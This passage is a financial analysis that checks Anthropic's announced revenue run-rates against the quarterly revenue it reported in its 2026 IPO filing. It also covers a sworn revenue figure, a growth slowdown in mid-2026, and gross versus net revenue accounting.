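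Auditors have checked only some of these numbers. The SEC requires a company of Anthropic's size to include three years of audited results in its S-1, in this case 2023 to 2025. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and so is the run-rate. Audited results for 2026 should come with the annual report in early 2027. Even so, a number in a prospectus carries more legal risk than one in a blog post, because US law lets buyers of the shares sue over any material misstatement in it.

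### The $81 billion figure

In the second amendment, Anthropic put its run-rate at about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item, quotes the company as saying that this was $10 billion more than on September 30. The September run-rate was therefore about $71 billion. Ehsan does the same subtraction and calculates growth of roughly 14% in a month. Because Anthropic rounded both numbers, the September figure could be from $70 billion to $72 billion, and the growth from 13% to 15%.

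The October figure has an advantage over all the earlier ones because Anthropic probably committed to its date before the month was over. When Anthropic filed its first amendment on November 2, the run-rate for October 31 was one of the items that "remain blank", in Rijo's words, so the original S-1 presumably had the same blank. If so, Anthropic could not wait for a favorable four weeks before choosing the date, as it could with the figures in its funding announcements.

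The $81 billion appears to have been the latest published run-rate in early December. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The prospectus that day still gave revenue only through September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The similarity between that amount and the run-rate is a coincidence.

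### Reported revenue by quarter

Anthropic's reported revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also gives $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025 and $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Subtracting the first three quarters from the full year leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth. The only figure for the end of 2024 is a less certain $197 million, which the newsletter capefearadvisors cited in October 2026, apparently for the fourth quarter.

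| Quarter | Reported revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue times four | Run-rates reported around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $197 million (apparently) | – | $0.8 billion | About $1 billion at year-end |
| Q1 2025 | $376 million | 91% | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion in early March, $2 billion around the end of March |
| Q2 2025 | $787 million | 109% | $3.1 billion | $3 billion at the end of May, over $4 billion by July 1 |
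| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion | Over $5 billion in August |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion | Nearly $7 billion in October, $9 billion at year-end |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion | $14 billion on February 12, $19 billion on March 3, over $30 billion on April 6 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | Over $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion on September 30 |

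When a company's sales are growing, a quarter's revenue times four should fall between the run-rates at the start and end of the quarter, as it does throughout the table. It should also be close to the run-rate in the middle of the quarter. It was $5.5 billion against a run-rate of "over $5 billion" in August 2025, and $46.2 billion against a run-rate of $47 billion in May 2026.

The accounts also support the claim that the run-rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It should have been between the annualized revenue of the quarter before ($0.8 billion) and the quarter after ($1.5 billion), and smooth growth would put it at about $1.09 billion. That estimate relies on the uncertain $197 million figure, but the audited total for 2024 also supports the claim. Smooth growth in the run-rate from $87 million to $1 billion over 2024 implies revenue of $374 million for the year, and Anthropic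 reported $386 million.

Sacra's estimates for 2024 match Anthropic's reported revenue much less closely. If the run-rate had been $316 million in March and $800 million in September, as Sacra estimated, revenue that year would have been about $530 million, over a third more than Anthropic reported.

The two leaked figures for March 2025, which seemed to imply implausibly fast growth, are compatible. The Information's $1.4 billion was a month's revenue times 12, so February's revenue was about $117 million. That leaves roughly $259 million of first-quarter revenue for January and March together. If January's revenue was between $83 million and $100 million, March's was between $159 million and $176 million. That is a run-rate of $1.9 billion to $2.1 billion, consistent with the $2 billion Reuters' source gave.

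Leaked investor documents were even more accurate. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg saw documents in August 2026 that put revenue at $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 and $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Both figures match the S-1.

Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was $4 billion in revenue, and the company beat it by about 15%.

### Checking the first quarter of 2026

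The jump from $9 billion to $30 billion drew the most suspicion, so it deserves a closer check. What follows is a calculation from published figures, and Anthropic has not published anything like it. If a run-rate grows smoothly from A to B over a quarter, the quarter's revenue is (B − A) / (4 × ln(B/A)). For the first quarter of 2026 that gives:

(30 − 9) / (4 × ln(30/9)) = 21 / 4.82 ≈ $4.4 billion

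Anthropic reported $4.731 billion, or 8% more. Inflated run-rates would have produced an error in the other direction.

The calculation is crude because Anthropic announced the $30 billion run-rate on April 6, six days after the quarter ended, and because growth during the quarter was uneven. A run-rate also averages the previous 28 days, so it reflects the pace of sales about two weeks before its date. The $9 billion figure for December 31 therefore reflects the pace around December 17, and the $30 billion figure the pace around March 23.

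Moving every announced figure back by two weeks and assuming smooth growth between them gives $4.75 billion for the quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. The match is partly luck, because several of the inputs are minimums and one date is a guess. For the June quarter, the same method gives between $11.5 billion and $12.1 billion, depending on when in May the run-rate crossed $47 billion. The reported figure was $11.555 billion. For the September quarter, the method gives $17.1 billion, compared with $16.956 billion reported.

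This is good evidence against large-scale inflation of the run-rates, but it can't verify any single one. If the true run-rate on April 6 was $25 billion, the implied first-quarter revenue would fall only to about $4.4 billion, 6% below the reported amount, a gap that would look like ordinary rounding. Both sets of numbers also come from Anthropic's own books, and no auditor has yet signed off on the 2026 figures.

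The method also works well only when the run-rate figures are close together in time. Applied to the whole of 2025 in one step, from a run-rate of $1 billion to one of $9 billion, the formula gives revenue of $3.6 billion, a fifth less than the audited $4.585 billion. The estimate is too low because growth was faster in the first half of the year, so sales reached a high level sooner than a smooth curve would suggest.

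### The sworn figure of $5 billion

The audited accounts settle the dispute over Krishna Rao's sworn statement that revenue to date exceeded $5 billion in his favor. According to Kwok's source, that figure covered revenue through December 2025. The accounts report revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025, a total of $5.012 billion.

That is a very close fit, and it removes the basis for the critics' argument. Without 2026, the total they built from the run-rates is about $3.2 billion for 2023 through 2025, while Anthropic's revenue for those years was $5 billion. flyingpenguin used this low estimate to conclude that the run-rates overstated the business.

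Rao's number was still a poor guide to the company's size when he gave it. By the method above, Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion more in January and February, which brought its total revenue to about $7.4 billion. "More than $5 billion" was still true, but readers who didn't know that the figure stopped at December had good reason to be puzzled.

### The slowdown in the summer of 2026

Revenue grew about 144% in the June quarter and about 47% in the September quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Over the same period, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

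Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic said cheaper new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back raises the growth rate only to about 52%. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors in practical quality. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions claims that usage is weak in summer.

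The run-rates give a better idea of the timing. The figure rose from over $65 billion at the end of July to only $71 billion two months later, or about 4% per 30 days. It then rose 14% in October. Mowshowitz had predicted that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter, and one month of data supports his prediction. The comparison slightly overstates the pickup, because the four weeks to September 30 included Labor Day, and losing one working day out of 20 could have lowered consumption fees for that period by up to 5%.

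The 47% quarterly growth was close to the 48% Anthropic recorded in the last quarter of 2025, just before the fastest six months in the table. At that earlier rate, revenue would have been about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but it was $4.7 billion.

Anthropic said in its S-1 that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. It added that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", in a passage quoted by IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Companies routinely include such warnings, but slower growth is nearly certain here, because another year of growth at 144% a quarter would take revenue to more than $400 billion a quarter by mid-2027.

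Annualized growth rates can mislead in the same way as run-rates. InterCapital, an investment company, wrote that Amodei had told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Reported revenue that quarter was 2.3 times that of the previous quarter and 12.6 times that of a year earlier. The 80 was probably an annualized growth rate. A run-rate that triples in one quarter would be 81 times as large after a year at that pace.

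Whether sales stay at their current level depends heavily on existing customers. Rijo cites net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. Total revenue for the quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the two figures are comparable, customers who were already buying in 2025 accounted for nearly three quarters of sales. They were mostly under no obligation to keep spending at that level.

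Anthropic's five largest customers brought in 21% of revenue in the September quarter, according to Sacra, which works out to about $3.6 billion, or an average of some $700 million each. Losing one customer of that size would cut the run-rate by about 4%, enough to cancel a typical month's growth in August or September.

### Gross and net revenue

Readers can't use the accounts to compare Anthropic's revenue directly with OpenAI's, because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented share). Under gross counting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net counting, it would record $80 of revenue and no expense, so its profit would be the same.

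US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the contract. A company counts the full price if it controls the service until the customer receives it, and only its own share if it arranges the sale for someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore both follow the rules and still report different revenue for similar sales.

Anthropic uses gross counting for both its run-rate and its reported revenue, which is why the two agree so well. If it had used net counting for reported revenue only, the run-rates would have been consistently higher than the quarterly revenue. The agreement therefore shows that Anthropic uses the same method for both, but it does not show how much money the partners keep.

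If partners kept 10% of Anthropic's total sales, net counting would have lowered the run-rate by $0.9 billion at the end of 2025 and by about $8 billion in October 2026. The slowdown from 144% to 47% would be the same under either method if the partners' share of sales stayed constant.
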